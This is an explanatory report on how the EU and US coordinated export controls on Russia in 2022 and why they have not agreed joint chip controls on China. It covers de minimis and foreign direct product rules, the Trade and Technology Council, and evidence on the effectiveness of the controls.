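# EU–US export control coordination: Russia sanctions and chip controls on China

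## What are export controls, and who sets them in the US and the EU?

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software and technology out of a territory or to particular users. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union and the United States imposed closely matching technology controls on Russia within about a day of each other. By December 2026, they had not adopted any joint controls on exports to China of advanced chips or the machines that make them.

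By the end of November 2026, the EU and the US openly disagreed over export controls on China. When EU trade ministers met on 30 November, five governments backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed POLITICO's reporting. The US bill would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European firms. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting. He also defended the EU's own controls as "effective", with "no leakage", in Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

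### What a control consists of

Most technology controls cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gives advanced electronics, toxins, missile technology and nuclear components as examples. Separate lists cover purely military goods.

Export controls normally start from a list that describes each item by its technical parameters, so that exporters can check their products against it. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the end user (the firm or body that will end up with the item) and the end use. The same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another. End-user and end-use controls can also cover items that are not on any control list. For example, a US exporter of ordinary goods may need a licence if the customer is on the Entity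 List, the US list of companies and persons subject to special licence requirements.

A licence is the government's permission for a given export. How officials review applications matters as much as whether they require one. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022), a law firm's guide to the American rules, describes two approaches. For many sensitive items going to countries such as China, officials judged case by case whether the use was civil or would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of the destination. For most of the 1,600 or more names then on the Entity List, they applied a presumption of denial, which meant they would refuse the licence unless the applicant gave them reason to grant it. This presumption comes close to a ban, although it is formally a licence requirement.

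Export controls differ from tariffs and asset freezes. A tariff is a tax, usually on imports, and a buyer who pays it gets the goods. An export control applies to goods being exported, and a buyer cannot lift it by paying. An asset freeze stops banks and others from dealing with the property of a named person or company, whatever the money would have bought. The word "sanctions" can cover several of these tools at once, and the EU's sanctions on Russia included export restrictions.

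### How American rules apply to goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for dual-use items. The regulations cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. The dispute with Europe is about goods that European firms make in Europe, some of which fall under US jurisdiction through two rules. Neither rule creates a licence requirement by itself. The seller still has to check the item, destination, end user and end use to determine whether a licence is needed.

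The de minimis rule works by value. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in its text of April 2026, a foreign-made product comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 per cent. "Controlled" is the important word. Only those American parts count that would themselves need a licence if someone shipped them alone to the same destination. The calculation is:

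share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product) × 100

Suppose a German firm sells a measuring machine for $10 million, and $4 million of that is American parts. Lasers and sensors that would need a licence for China account for $2 million, and the rest is motors and cables that would not. The controlled share is 20 per cent, so the firm can sell the machine to China without falling under this rule. If the lasers and sensors cost $2.6 million and the machine's price stayed the same, the share would be 26 per cent and the rule would apply. For a sale to Iran, the rule would apply even at 20 per cent.

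A firm close to the threshold can drop below it by replacing an American part with a Japanese or European one. Technology trade associations on both sides of the Atlantic have complained about this incentive to avoid US technology, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. But for some products the threshold is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China fall under the regulations if they contain even one American chip of a specified kind, though the rule has exceptions.

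The foreign direct product rule can cover a product because of the technology, software or equipment used to make it, even if the product contains no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *foreign direct product rules analysis table* defines a direct product as the "immediate product" that results directly from the use of technology or software. The rule also covers the output of a factory whose essential equipment (a category that includes testing equipment) is itself a direct product of American technology.

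Suppose an Austrian factory makes a $5 control chip to an Austrian design. The chip contains nothing American, so its de minimis share is zero. Of the 300 machines on the production line, 299 have no connection with the United States. The other is a tester that its maker built directly from American technology on the relevant list. Because the chip passes through that tester, the factory needs a US licence to ship it if it knows the customer will put it into equipment for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that BIS targeted with one of these rules in August 2020. This rule does not apply if the factory sells the same chip to a French carmaker and no Huawei company has any part in the deal.

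The Austrian firm cannot escape the direct product rule by changing the parts in its chip. It would have to replace the tester, and few advanced chip factories could replace all their American equipment. That makes the rule far stronger than the de minimis rule. However, it covers only direct products. If a foreign company's own technology that is not subject to the regulations comes between the American know-how and the finished item, Akin Gump considers the item an indirect product that the rule should not cover, but warns that the answer in any real case depends heavily on the facts.

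The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules, the first of which dates from 1959. Each rule covers certain products when they are linked to certain destinations or users, so BIS can reach a new target by writing a rule for a new combination. There were four rules in early February 2022. BIS has since added others, including rules for Russia and Belarus, for Iran, and for supercomputers in China.

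According to Akin Gump, the legal basis for applying American financial sanctions abroad is mainly the use of the dollar, whereas for the direct product rules it is the use of American equipment, software and technology. A European company that invoices in euros may therefore still need permission from the US government.

### Who decides

In the US, the executive branch decides which exports to control. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to identify technologies to control, and some of its rules take effect as soon as they are released. The State Department separately controls weapons exports, and the Treasury administers embargoes and financial sanctions.

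The European Commission, the EU's executive, maintains the common list of dual-use items (Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation), which every member state must apply. CEPA estimated that updating the list takes about a year. The licensing authorities of the 27 member states decide on license applications, and each government may add items through a national control list. Sanctions require the agreement of all 27 governments in the Council.

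### The multilateral regimes

Most items on the US and EU control lists come from four groups of governments that agree on what their members should control. Each member then writes the agreed items into its own law. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and related dual-use technologies, so it is the important one for electronics and chips.

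Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus, so a single objection can keep an item off the list. The European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies this way. This harms the EU more than the United States, which can add items to its own list without the other members' agreement, as it did for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The EU takes Annex I largely from the regimes and has very little power to add common controls without them.

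The regimes also have a narrow purpose, which is to keep weapons and the means of making them from those who might misuse them. CEPA doubted that they could serve the much broader aim of holding back another country's technological rise.

Still, the system has not stopped altogether. In September 2026 the Commission updated Annex I to reflect decisions that Wassenaar and two of the other regimes took in 2025, along with further commitments that EU member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists among the additions some advanced computing chips and equipment for cleaning wafers and for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns. But Annex I applies to exports from the EU in general, and the update was not a joint measure with Washington against China.

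### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip designers such as Nvidia draw up circuits, and factories print them on silicon wafers using machines from toolmakers. Taiwan's TSMC owns the most advanced factories. Export controls on chips can stop a country from buying them, while controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop it from making its own.

Europe's strength is in chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. Its key suppliers include the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, so restrictions on ASML also affect German industry. In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* estimated that the American bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

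The next most advanced type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and holds a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, hence "immersion". The physics of the difference is fairly simple. The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33. With k at 0.3, that gives about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and 12 for EUV.

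The gap is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. A factory with immersion DUV machines can produce much finer features by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, though this adds steps, defects and cost. A ban on EUV sales alone therefore leaves China a slower and more expensive route to quite advanced chips, which is why governments have also argued over immersion DUV. ASML has competition from Japan in immersion machines. Japan added these machines, also called "ArF-wet", to its control list for all regions in July 2023, according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*. American controls on chipmaking equipment could be only partly effective unless the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar ones.

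### The Trade and Technology Council

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU and the US already had a forum for discussing export controls, the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The EU had proposed it in December 2020, and the two sides announced it at their summit in June 2021. Three US cabinet members and the EU commissioners for trade and competition led it. Ten working groups did the technical work, and Working Group 7 dealt with export controls on dual-use items. Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, credits the TTC with easing some of the cooperation on Russia.

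The TTC was a forum for coordination and could not bind either side. Unlike a trade agreement, it needed no negotiating mandate or ratification, but neither side could enforce the other's promises. China was an awkward subject from the beginning. Schneider-Petsinger found that eight of the ten groups touched on it in some way. Yet European officials repeatedly insisted that the TTC must not become a "China-bashing" forum. In their early joint statements, the two sides expressed concern about "certain actors" that fuse civil and military technology, without naming China.

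## How did the EU and the US align their controls on Russia within days?

The EU and the US could act within days because their officials had been planning the measures since late 2021 and had settled most of the details before the invasion. The US rule took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, and the Council of the EU adopted its restrictions the next day. The US also exempted countries with similar controls from its new rules on goods made abroad, a concession that mattered a great deal in Europe.

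### Planning before the invasion

Both sides had restricted some exports to Russia since its occupation of Crimea in 2014. The EU's Regulation 833/2014 originally banned sales of dual-use items for military use or to military users in Russia. It also required prior authorisation for certain oil technologies, according to the recitals of the law that amended it in February 2022, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (Council of the European Union, 2022). Civilian buyers in Russia could still obtain dual-use items under the ordinary rules. The American measures of 2014 were also limited, and included licence requirements for certain Russian entities and for items intended for specified industries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule (2022).

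In November 2021, senior US officials concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade. The Wall Street Journal's *Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions* traces the sanctions programme to a meeting in the White House Situation Room shortly before Thanksgiving. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen began calling her counterparts abroad. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen visited the White House that month. Daleep Singh, an economic adviser on the National Security Council, was present, according to Lost in EU's *Europe's American president*, a blog summary of Politico's reporting.

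In December Singh began discussing sanctions with Björn Seibert, the head of von der Leyen's cabinet. They focused on Russia's state-owned banks and on export controls. Singh (2023) told a US Senate committee that they had looked for things the allies produced that Russia needed and could not easily replace.

Europe had far more trade to lose than the United States. The EU exported about $100 billion of goods to Russia in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, while direct US exports came to less than $10 billion. In *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), then a senior official at BIS, put the American share of Russia's imports at about 5 per cent and the whole coalition's share at roughly 50 per cent. On her figures, a US ban on American goods alone would have left about 95 per cent of Russia's imports unaffected.

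Many EU officials hesitated, and some doubted that Russia would invade. Seibert met national representatives in groups of four or five to prevent leaks. In these meetings, which he called "confessionals", he asked which exports each country could give up and where it expected legal or political trouble. The EU needed every member state to take part, because a Russian company could otherwise buy a product from any country that had not controlled it.

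Serious technical talks began in late January 2022. Working Group 7 of the Trade and Technology Council first met on 26 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2022). Around the same time, Matthew Borman, who had worked at the Commerce Department for three decades, began speaking almost daily with the Commission and other governments. The department held more than 50 discussions with foreign officials between the end of January and 24 February, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia* (2022).

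Kendler and colleagues from the Treasury travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin in February. Borman then spent a week in Brussels, where he and an aerospace engineer went through spreadsheets of product descriptions with the Commission's trade department. EU specialists needed three days just to convert the American product codes for use in Europe.

European governments bargained over what the controls would cover. They wanted Russia to keep access to some safety goods, such as nuclear reactor components, and at least one country wanted car exports to continue. When talks stalled, American negotiators put the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on the phone. According to *'Do the right thing'*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, she recalled telling her counterparts, "Do the right thing." She warned them that they would not want to be holdouts once the body bags were coming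 out of Ukraine.

Raimondo attributed the speed of the agreement to the threat of an imminent attack. The EU was already considering its own penalties in January, when an EU diplomat described possible measures, including an export ban, to the Associated Press. Washington had also made part of its plan public. In *Toward a New Transatlantic Approach to Russia Sanctions*, a think-tank report from before the invasion, Fishman, Kendall-Taylor and Stent (2022) noted that the US might write a foreign direct product rule for Russia.

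The allies agreed to freeze the Russian central bank's assets within days of the invasion, without the advance discussions that preceded the export controls. US officials had not raised the freeze with them earlier for fear that Russia would move its money. The export controls would have been very hard to produce in a weekend because they needed matching descriptions of thousands of products in the laws of more than 30 countries, whereas a freeze needs a decision about only one institution's property.

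### How the American rule worked

The US control list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. The rule of 24 February required a licence to send Russia any item in Categories 3 to 9 that was subject to US jurisdiction. These categories cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine goods, and aerospace. The requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within Russia.

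The most sensitive items in these categories already needed a licence, so the new requirement mattered more for lower-level goods, such as civil aircraft parts, which companies had often been able to sell to Russia without one. BIS argued that Russia depended on such parts and could not make all of them itself. Kendler said BIS had selected 52 entries on the control list that until then only the US had controlled, for what it calls "anti-terrorism" reasons.

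BIS then made it much harder to get a licence. Because Russia had used chemical weapons to poison its own nationals, a 1991 US law already put most applications for multilaterally controlled items under a presumption of denial. The new rule replaced this with a policy of denial, which left applicants almost no room to argue. BIS kept case-by-case review for purposes such as flight safety, maritime safety, humanitarian needs, government space cooperation and civil telecommunications. Applications from Western companies' subsidiaries in Russia also qualified for this review.

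Some exports needed no licence, including equipment for visiting journalists and, for eligible users, consumer devices such as phones. Doug Jacobson, a Washington trade lawyer, said the measure was "not a full-scale embargo by any means" (Freifeld, 2022, *Exceptions to U.S. curbs on Russia seen weakening impact*).

BIS also added two foreign direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for its military end users. A foreign-made item fell under the country rule if all of the following were true:

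- The item had its own entry on the US control list. Ordinary goods without an entry, which BIS labels EAR99, stayed outside.
- The item was the direct product of American technology or software in Categories 3 to 9, or came from a plant whose essential equipment was such a product.
- The seller knew that the item was going to Russia, or into a listed part or piece of equipment made in Russia or destined for it.

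The military end-user rule applied to Russian organisations named on the Entity List. There were 49 at first, and BIS had moved 45 of them from a less restrictive list. The rule covered goods made with American technology or software from any of the ten categories, including ordinary EAR99 goods other than food and medicine. BIS would refuse every licence application. The New York Times wrote that some entities with military ties could not import "so much as a pencil or toothbrush".

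BIS expected about 2,000 additional licence applications a year from the country rule on foreign products, compared with only 350 from the basic licence requirement. This suggests that much of the rule's reach lay outside the United States.

### The exclusion that made alignment attractive

Without an exemption, the country rule would have applied to European factories that used American tools or software. European governments had long objected to US rules that applied outside the United States. American officials offered to exempt countries from the two new direct product rules if they imposed their own controls on Russia. Borman told The New York Times that the exclusion "was really the key piece".

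BIS put the exempt countries on the Russia Exclusions List. The first version included all 27 EU member states, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea joined in March, bringing the total to 33. A country qualified by committing to "substantially similar" controls under its own law, even if they were not yet in force. The EU benefited from this because its exemption took effect on 24 February, a day before the Council adopted the regulation.

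The list also relaxed the de minimis rule. Suppose American parts make up 30 per cent of the value of a French instrument, and all of them fall under the lower-level entries that BIS had just restricted for Russia. Those parts would normally count as controlled content and put the instrument over the 25 per cent threshold. If the maker shipped from France, they did not count, so the controlled share was zero. More sensitive American parts still counted. The exclusion also did not cover American goods themselves, so a French dealer still needed a US licence to resell a US-made sensor to Russia.

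The offer changed the choice for a government that was unsure about joining. Many of its high-tech exporters would lose their Russian customers either way, because BIS would refuse them licences under the direct product rules, but by joining, the government could at least apply its own law through its own officials. The offer was a reward backed by a threat, and the two are difficult to separate. It does not fully explain why governments joined, however, because they also had to restrict goods made without American technology, which the US rules could not have covered.

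The United States gained as well. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that allied countries would be "active partners in enforcement efforts", so Washington would not have to police its rules abroad alone. Kendler said that her colleagues also considered industry's complaints about the reach of American controls when they wrote the exclusion. BIS used a similar exemption for some allies in its chip tool rule of December 2024.

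### What the EU adopted

The Council used its sanctions powers to pass Regulation 2022/328, which amended Regulation 833/2014. The old ban on dual-use exports had covered only military uses and users. The new Article 2 banned the sale of every item in Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation to anyone in Russia, with limited exceptions.

Article 2a went beyond Annex I by banning goods and technology that "might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement", which the Council listed in a new Annex VII. Kendler said the EU and the other partners had adopted the American list of 52 entries, which the EU called the "Advanced Technology List". The annex includes some ordinary goods, such as truck engines of 298 kilowatts or more, marine engines and scuba gear.

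This kind of control was new for Europe. Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, testified to the UK Parliament that before February 2022 allies had been reluctant to restrict items that none of the multilateral regimes had listed, or had lacked the legal power to do so. He added that European authorities had taken the lead on some items that the United States had not controlled before. For example, the EU regulation of 25 February banned exports of oil refining equipment, while the US rule of the previous day added no new controls on such equipment.

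The EU also listed its partner countries, in Annex VIII. It defined a partner as a country with export controls "substantially equivalent" to its own, a phrase close to the American wording. At first the annex named only the United States. In May 2022 the Commission planned to add the United Kingdom and South Korea, and officials intended to invite Norway.

The EU's list served a different purpose from the US list, because the EU had no foreign direct product rule from which to exempt partner countries. The EU's list allowed national authorities to license exports for civilian use to Russian subsidiaries of companies from partner countries, and provided for the exchange of information with partner governments. This exchange was slow to develop. By late May 2022 the US had shared some information with member states, but several of them doubted that the EU's internal database for sensitive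 licensing data was the right place for a regular exchange with countries outside the EU.

The two laws compare as follows.

| | US rule of 24 February 2022 | EU regulation of 25 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Licence requirement with a policy of denial | Ban, with authorisations on stated grounds |
| Technology beyond the multilateral lists | 52 entries that the US had controlled alone | Annex VII, modelled on the same entries |
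| Military buyers | 49 named entities; nearly all goods, including unlisted ones | Entities named in Annex IV; tighter limits on Annex I and Annex VII items |
| Goods made abroad | Two foreign direct product rules, plus the de minimis rule | No equivalent |
| Partner list | 32 countries, exempt from the direct product rules | The United States only; a licensing route for partner-owned firms and exchange of information |
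| Contracts signed before the controls | No separate ground for approval | Possible authorisation for civilian sales under contracts from before 26 February, if requested before 1 May |
| Oil refining equipment | No new controls | Ban |

The two laws also had closely matching exceptions for humanitarian needs, news media, consumer devices, software updates, maritime safety, civil telecommunications and space cooperation. The EU text also allowed authorisations for the operation and safety of civil nuclear facilities, which reflects the concern about reactor parts that European officials raised in the talks.

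### An example: a German machine tool

Suppose that a German company uses American software to build a machine tool, and that a Russian manufacturer of lorry parts orders it.

Without the exclusion, the German company would first have to find out which category of the US control list the software falls under. Machine-tool software is normally in Category 2, which the country rule does not cover. If that were the only American software involved, the company would not need a US licence under that rule. If the machine were the direct product of software in Categories 3 to 9 and had its own entry on the control list, the company would need a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. The company would also have to assess any American parts and programs inside the finished machine separately under the de minimis rule.

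If the buyer is one of the 49 military end users, however, software from Category 2 is enough to bring the machine under US control, even if the machine is too simple to be on the list. BIS would refuse the licence in every case.

Germany is on the list of excluded countries, so neither direct product rule requires a US licence. The sale is instead governed by EU law, which prohibits it if the machine is precise enough to appear in Annex I, whether the software is American or German. The German authorities could make an exception for a plant in Russia owned by a German or American company, provided that it had no military customers or purposes.

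A simpler machine that appears in neither Annex I nor Annex VII falls outside both bans. The German company could sell it to the manufacturer of lorry parts. It might also be able to sell it to a military buyer, unless end-use controls or financial sanctions prevented the sale. The American rule for military end users would have covered the military sale. Kendler acknowledged that partners had dealt with such buyers "in different ways", some with their own lists and others with financial sanctions.

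The exclusion therefore reduced coverage slightly, but in return the coalition gained control over advanced European machines that did not rely on American technology. This gain mattered far more because so much of Russia's trade was with Europe.

### Was the Trade and Technology Council indispensable?

The leaders of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council met at Paris-Saclay, France, on 16 May 2022. In their *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), they called the foundation they had built through the council "indispensable" for cooperation on export controls and sanctions against Russia.

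Raimondo said that the council's work had laid the foundation for swift collaboration, Agence Europe reported. A senior Commission official told reporters that people in the working groups already knew each other when Russia invaded, so it was "easy for us to change track", according to DW's *Trans-Atlantic pushback against Moscow* (2022). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* (2022) also credited the export control group with a "prominent role", but relied partly on the Paris-Saclay statement. Most of this praise came from people who ran the council or worked in it, and so had an interest in its success.

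The dates fit the claim poorly. Yellen began her calls in late 2021, and Singh and Seibert were discussing export controls in December. The working group first met on 26 January and did not meet again until June. Before the invasion, its public work consisted mainly of an online event for businesses in October 2021 and a request for comments that closed on 14 January, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-EU TTC*. In the May annex on export controls, the two sides said they had "consolidated" a work programme in January. Yet the Council's record of a meeting one week after Paris-Saclay shows that member states were still revising the programme and the two sides planned to adopt it in June.

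The annex is also more modest than the main statement. In it, the two sides wrote that the process, especially its technical aspects, "was facilitated on the margins" of the working group. Member states' export control officials had reviewed the annex in several rounds, while their ambassadors had coordinated the main statement. The officials were closest to the work and may well have preferred the more careful wording.

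Most press accounts credit direct contacts. The Wall Street Journal described a channel between the White House and von der Leyen's office, and a later Journal profile, republished by To Vima, gave von der Leyen and Seibert a central part. *New US Export Controls* (2023), from the German research institute SWP, concluded that the coalition had acted "outside of any formal arrangement". Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the coalition at the same time as the EU, though they were not members of the council. The US and the EU had also coordinated their sanctions in 2014, seven years before the council existed.

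The detailed accounts by The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press describe calls and visits between capitals. They do not mention officials working out the controls at meetings of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, although all its members took part from the start.

The council probably helped. BIS and the Commission's trade department handled both the council's export control work and the Russia talks, so their contacts overlapped. The best evidence is Kendler's remark that she and her colleagues wrote the exclusion with the council's goals and the business comments in mind. But in the same speech she said that the Russia response had "jump-started the work of the TTC", which reverses the order in the joint statement. "Useful" would therefore be a fairer word than "indispensable". The political agreement came through other channels, and the imminent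 invasion gave governments a reason to accept the cost.

The two sides hoped to build on this success. In the May annex, they described their work on Russia and Belarus as a reference for "common approaches in other areas of export controls". They also planned to review good licensing practice for semiconductors and other sectors before the next meeting. They barely mentioned China in the joint statement.

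## Did the joint controls on Russia work, and did the cooperation last?

The joint controls made military-related technology scarcer and more expensive in Russia but did not cut off the supply. The allies' direct sales of the most important goods almost ended, and Russia partly replaced them with Chinese products and with Western goods that traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere resold. The EU and the US worked increasingly closely against this trade until 2024. Both kept their controls after that, but by mid-2026 the EU was still extending its measures, while the US had gone eight months without adding a company to its Entity List.

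### From matching lists to joint enforcement

Exporters can check their goods against the technical descriptions in the February 2022 rules, but a customs officer in a transit country may have little more than the shipping papers. In 2023 the EU, the US, the UK and Japan began publishing the Common High Priority List, a much shorter list of goods identified by customs code. Its 50 six-digit codes come from the Harmonized System, the classification used by customs services worldwide.

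According to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), the partners chose goods that had been found in Russian military systems on the battlefield, or that Russia needed to develop, make or use those systems. The systems included the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 attack helicopter. Outside government, the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, did similar work for a joint study in January 2024, examining almost 2,800 foreign components from destroyed or captured Russian equipment.

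The list grew as more evidence came in. The Bureau of Industry and Security published 38 codes in July 2023 and later added seven, some for heavy-vehicle bearings and navigation antennae. Five codes for computer-controlled machine tools brought the total to 50 in February 2024. The bureau's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) gives the reasons for the ranking.

| Tier | Codes | Examples | Why the partners ranked it there |
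|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Processors, memory and other integrated circuits | Critical for precision-guided weapons; Russia lacks its own production and few manufacturers exist |
| 2 | 5 | Network routers, radio navigation devices, capacitors | Russia may make some, but prefers to buy from the allies |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, digital cameras | Used in weapons, but available from more suppliers |
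| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, telescopic sights, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other parts used in weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Oscilloscopes, chipmaking machines, printed circuits | Used to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines | Used to cut metal parts precisely |

Exporters, banks and customs officers use the list to decide which shipments to check. The partners' laws already prohibited sales of these goods to Russia, so the list is not itself a ban. Its codes are broad, and the one for processors covers chips for household goods as well as missiles, so a match is only a reason to ask questions. The UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) is also available in Russian, Turkish, Mandarin, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh and Uzbek, the languages of the places the goods were travelling through.

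Sharing licence denials was harder. If Germany refuses a sale, the buyer can try a supplier in another allied country, where officials may not know about the refusal. According to the Council of the European Union, member states were still unsure in May 2022 about using the EU's licensing database to share denials with partner countries, so the Commission asked them to report denials case by case in the meantime. EU governments shared more with each other, and by January 2024 they were also reporting the few exports to Russia they had approved, according to the European Commission's white paper.

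The partners also approached transit countries together. In a joint statement carried by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, the members of the Trade and Technology Council said they were coordinating their "engagements with third countries" and their training of officials there. EU teams abroad already talked to their American counterparts to avoid "outreach fatigue" among governments that were receiving one delegation after another.

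In December 2023 the Council of the EU added Article 12g to Regulation 833/2014. Since March 2024 it has required exporters to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in contracts for high-priority goods and some other sensitive items, unless the buyer is in a partner country such as the United States. The contract must also give the seller an adequate remedy if the buyer breaks the clause. The US did not require a clause, but in August 2024 BIS recommended contract language for preventing diversion, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Either kind of clause binds the first buyer, but the manufacturer may never learn who buys the goods after that.

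Both sides could also blacklist the middlemen. In the same month BIS added 63 entities in Russia, 42 in China and eight in Turkey to the Entity List, along with others in Central Asia, the Gulf and Canada. By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had listed more than 900 foreign entities for supporting Russia's military, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Several of the experts GAO interviewed complained that new companies replaced the listed ones.

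Threatening banks may have worked better than pursuing traders. In December 2023 President Biden authorised secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. India is the clearest example. Its monthly sales to Russia of Tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and cameras, rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a KSE Institute study (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), attributes the fall mainly to a warning letter that the US Treasury reportedly sent to Indian banks in July. Sales still rose in August, possibly because orders were already under way.

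### Did the allies stop selling to Russia?

The allies' rules matched well enough that Russian buyers mostly could not move their orders from one allied country to another, though that alone does not show that the goods stopped reaching Russia. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, which had been the largest allied suppliers of priority goods, reported steep and immediate declines in these exports. South Korea and Taiwan continued to report substantial exports until early 2023, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the July edition of the KSE series.

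Figures from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, show how the routes changed. bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* gives these shares of Russia's imports of battlefield goods by place of shipment:

| Shipped from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
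| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The law caused only part of the fall in Western sales. Many companies left Russia because they feared future sanctions or damage to their reputation, and they would have stopped selling even if the rules had been less closely aligned. Still, in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) used an event study to compare trade before and after the embargoes took effect, and found that direct EU exports of the embargoed goods fell sharply and immediately.

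The allies' exports to Russia's neighbours are more suspicious. Russia belongs to a customs union with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, so goods can enter Russia from those countries with few checks. Allied exports of network equipment to these countries rose after the invasion, mainly because Sweden, the United States and Latvia exported more. There was no similar rise from the Netherlands, which had been Russia's main supplier of such equipment. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the allies had rerouted priority goods through the customs union on a large scale. The larger flows went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, whose normal trade with the allies is so large that extra goods for Russia do not stand out in the statistics.

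### Did the goods stop arriving?

GAO found that US agencies never set a target for how far Russia's imports should fall, so there is no official standard for success. By GAO's count, global exports of priority goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. Adjusted for inflation, the 2023 figure was a third below the 2021 level. Exports in the two tiers that matter most for missiles and drones continued to fall in 2023, and the recovery came from Tiers 3 and 4.

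The KSE researchers found a larger fall, with Russia's imports of priority goods down by more than half for an extended period. By 2025 these imports had not returned to pre-war levels, although Russia's arms factories needed more of the goods than before. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so both counts rely on exports reported by other countries. The Emirates report no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's figures end in early 2024. Governments under pressure from the allies also have a reason to hide such trade. Risinger and colleagues compared the reports with Russian customs records and concluded that exporters, especially in China and Hong Kong, had understated their sales.

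*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of Finland paper, avoided this problem by using Russia's own customs records. The Western bans covered goods accounting for 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The paper compares sanctioned with unsanctioned products before and after the invasion (difference-in-differences), so anything that affected all imports equally, such as a weak rouble or closed airspace, should cancel out. Imports of a banned product from the countries that had banned it fell by 55 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or 62 per cent according to its summary. Once substitutes and rerouted goods are counted, total imports of sanctioned products were still down 27 per cent through 2023.

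The paper also finds that Russian firms that had relied on imports before they were sanctioned cut their output by 14 per cent, and neither competitors nor new firms made up the loss. Companies in the military supply chain suffered similar declines. This is probably the best evidence that the controls affected production as well as trade, though the data stop at the end of 2023 and Russia has had time to adapt since.

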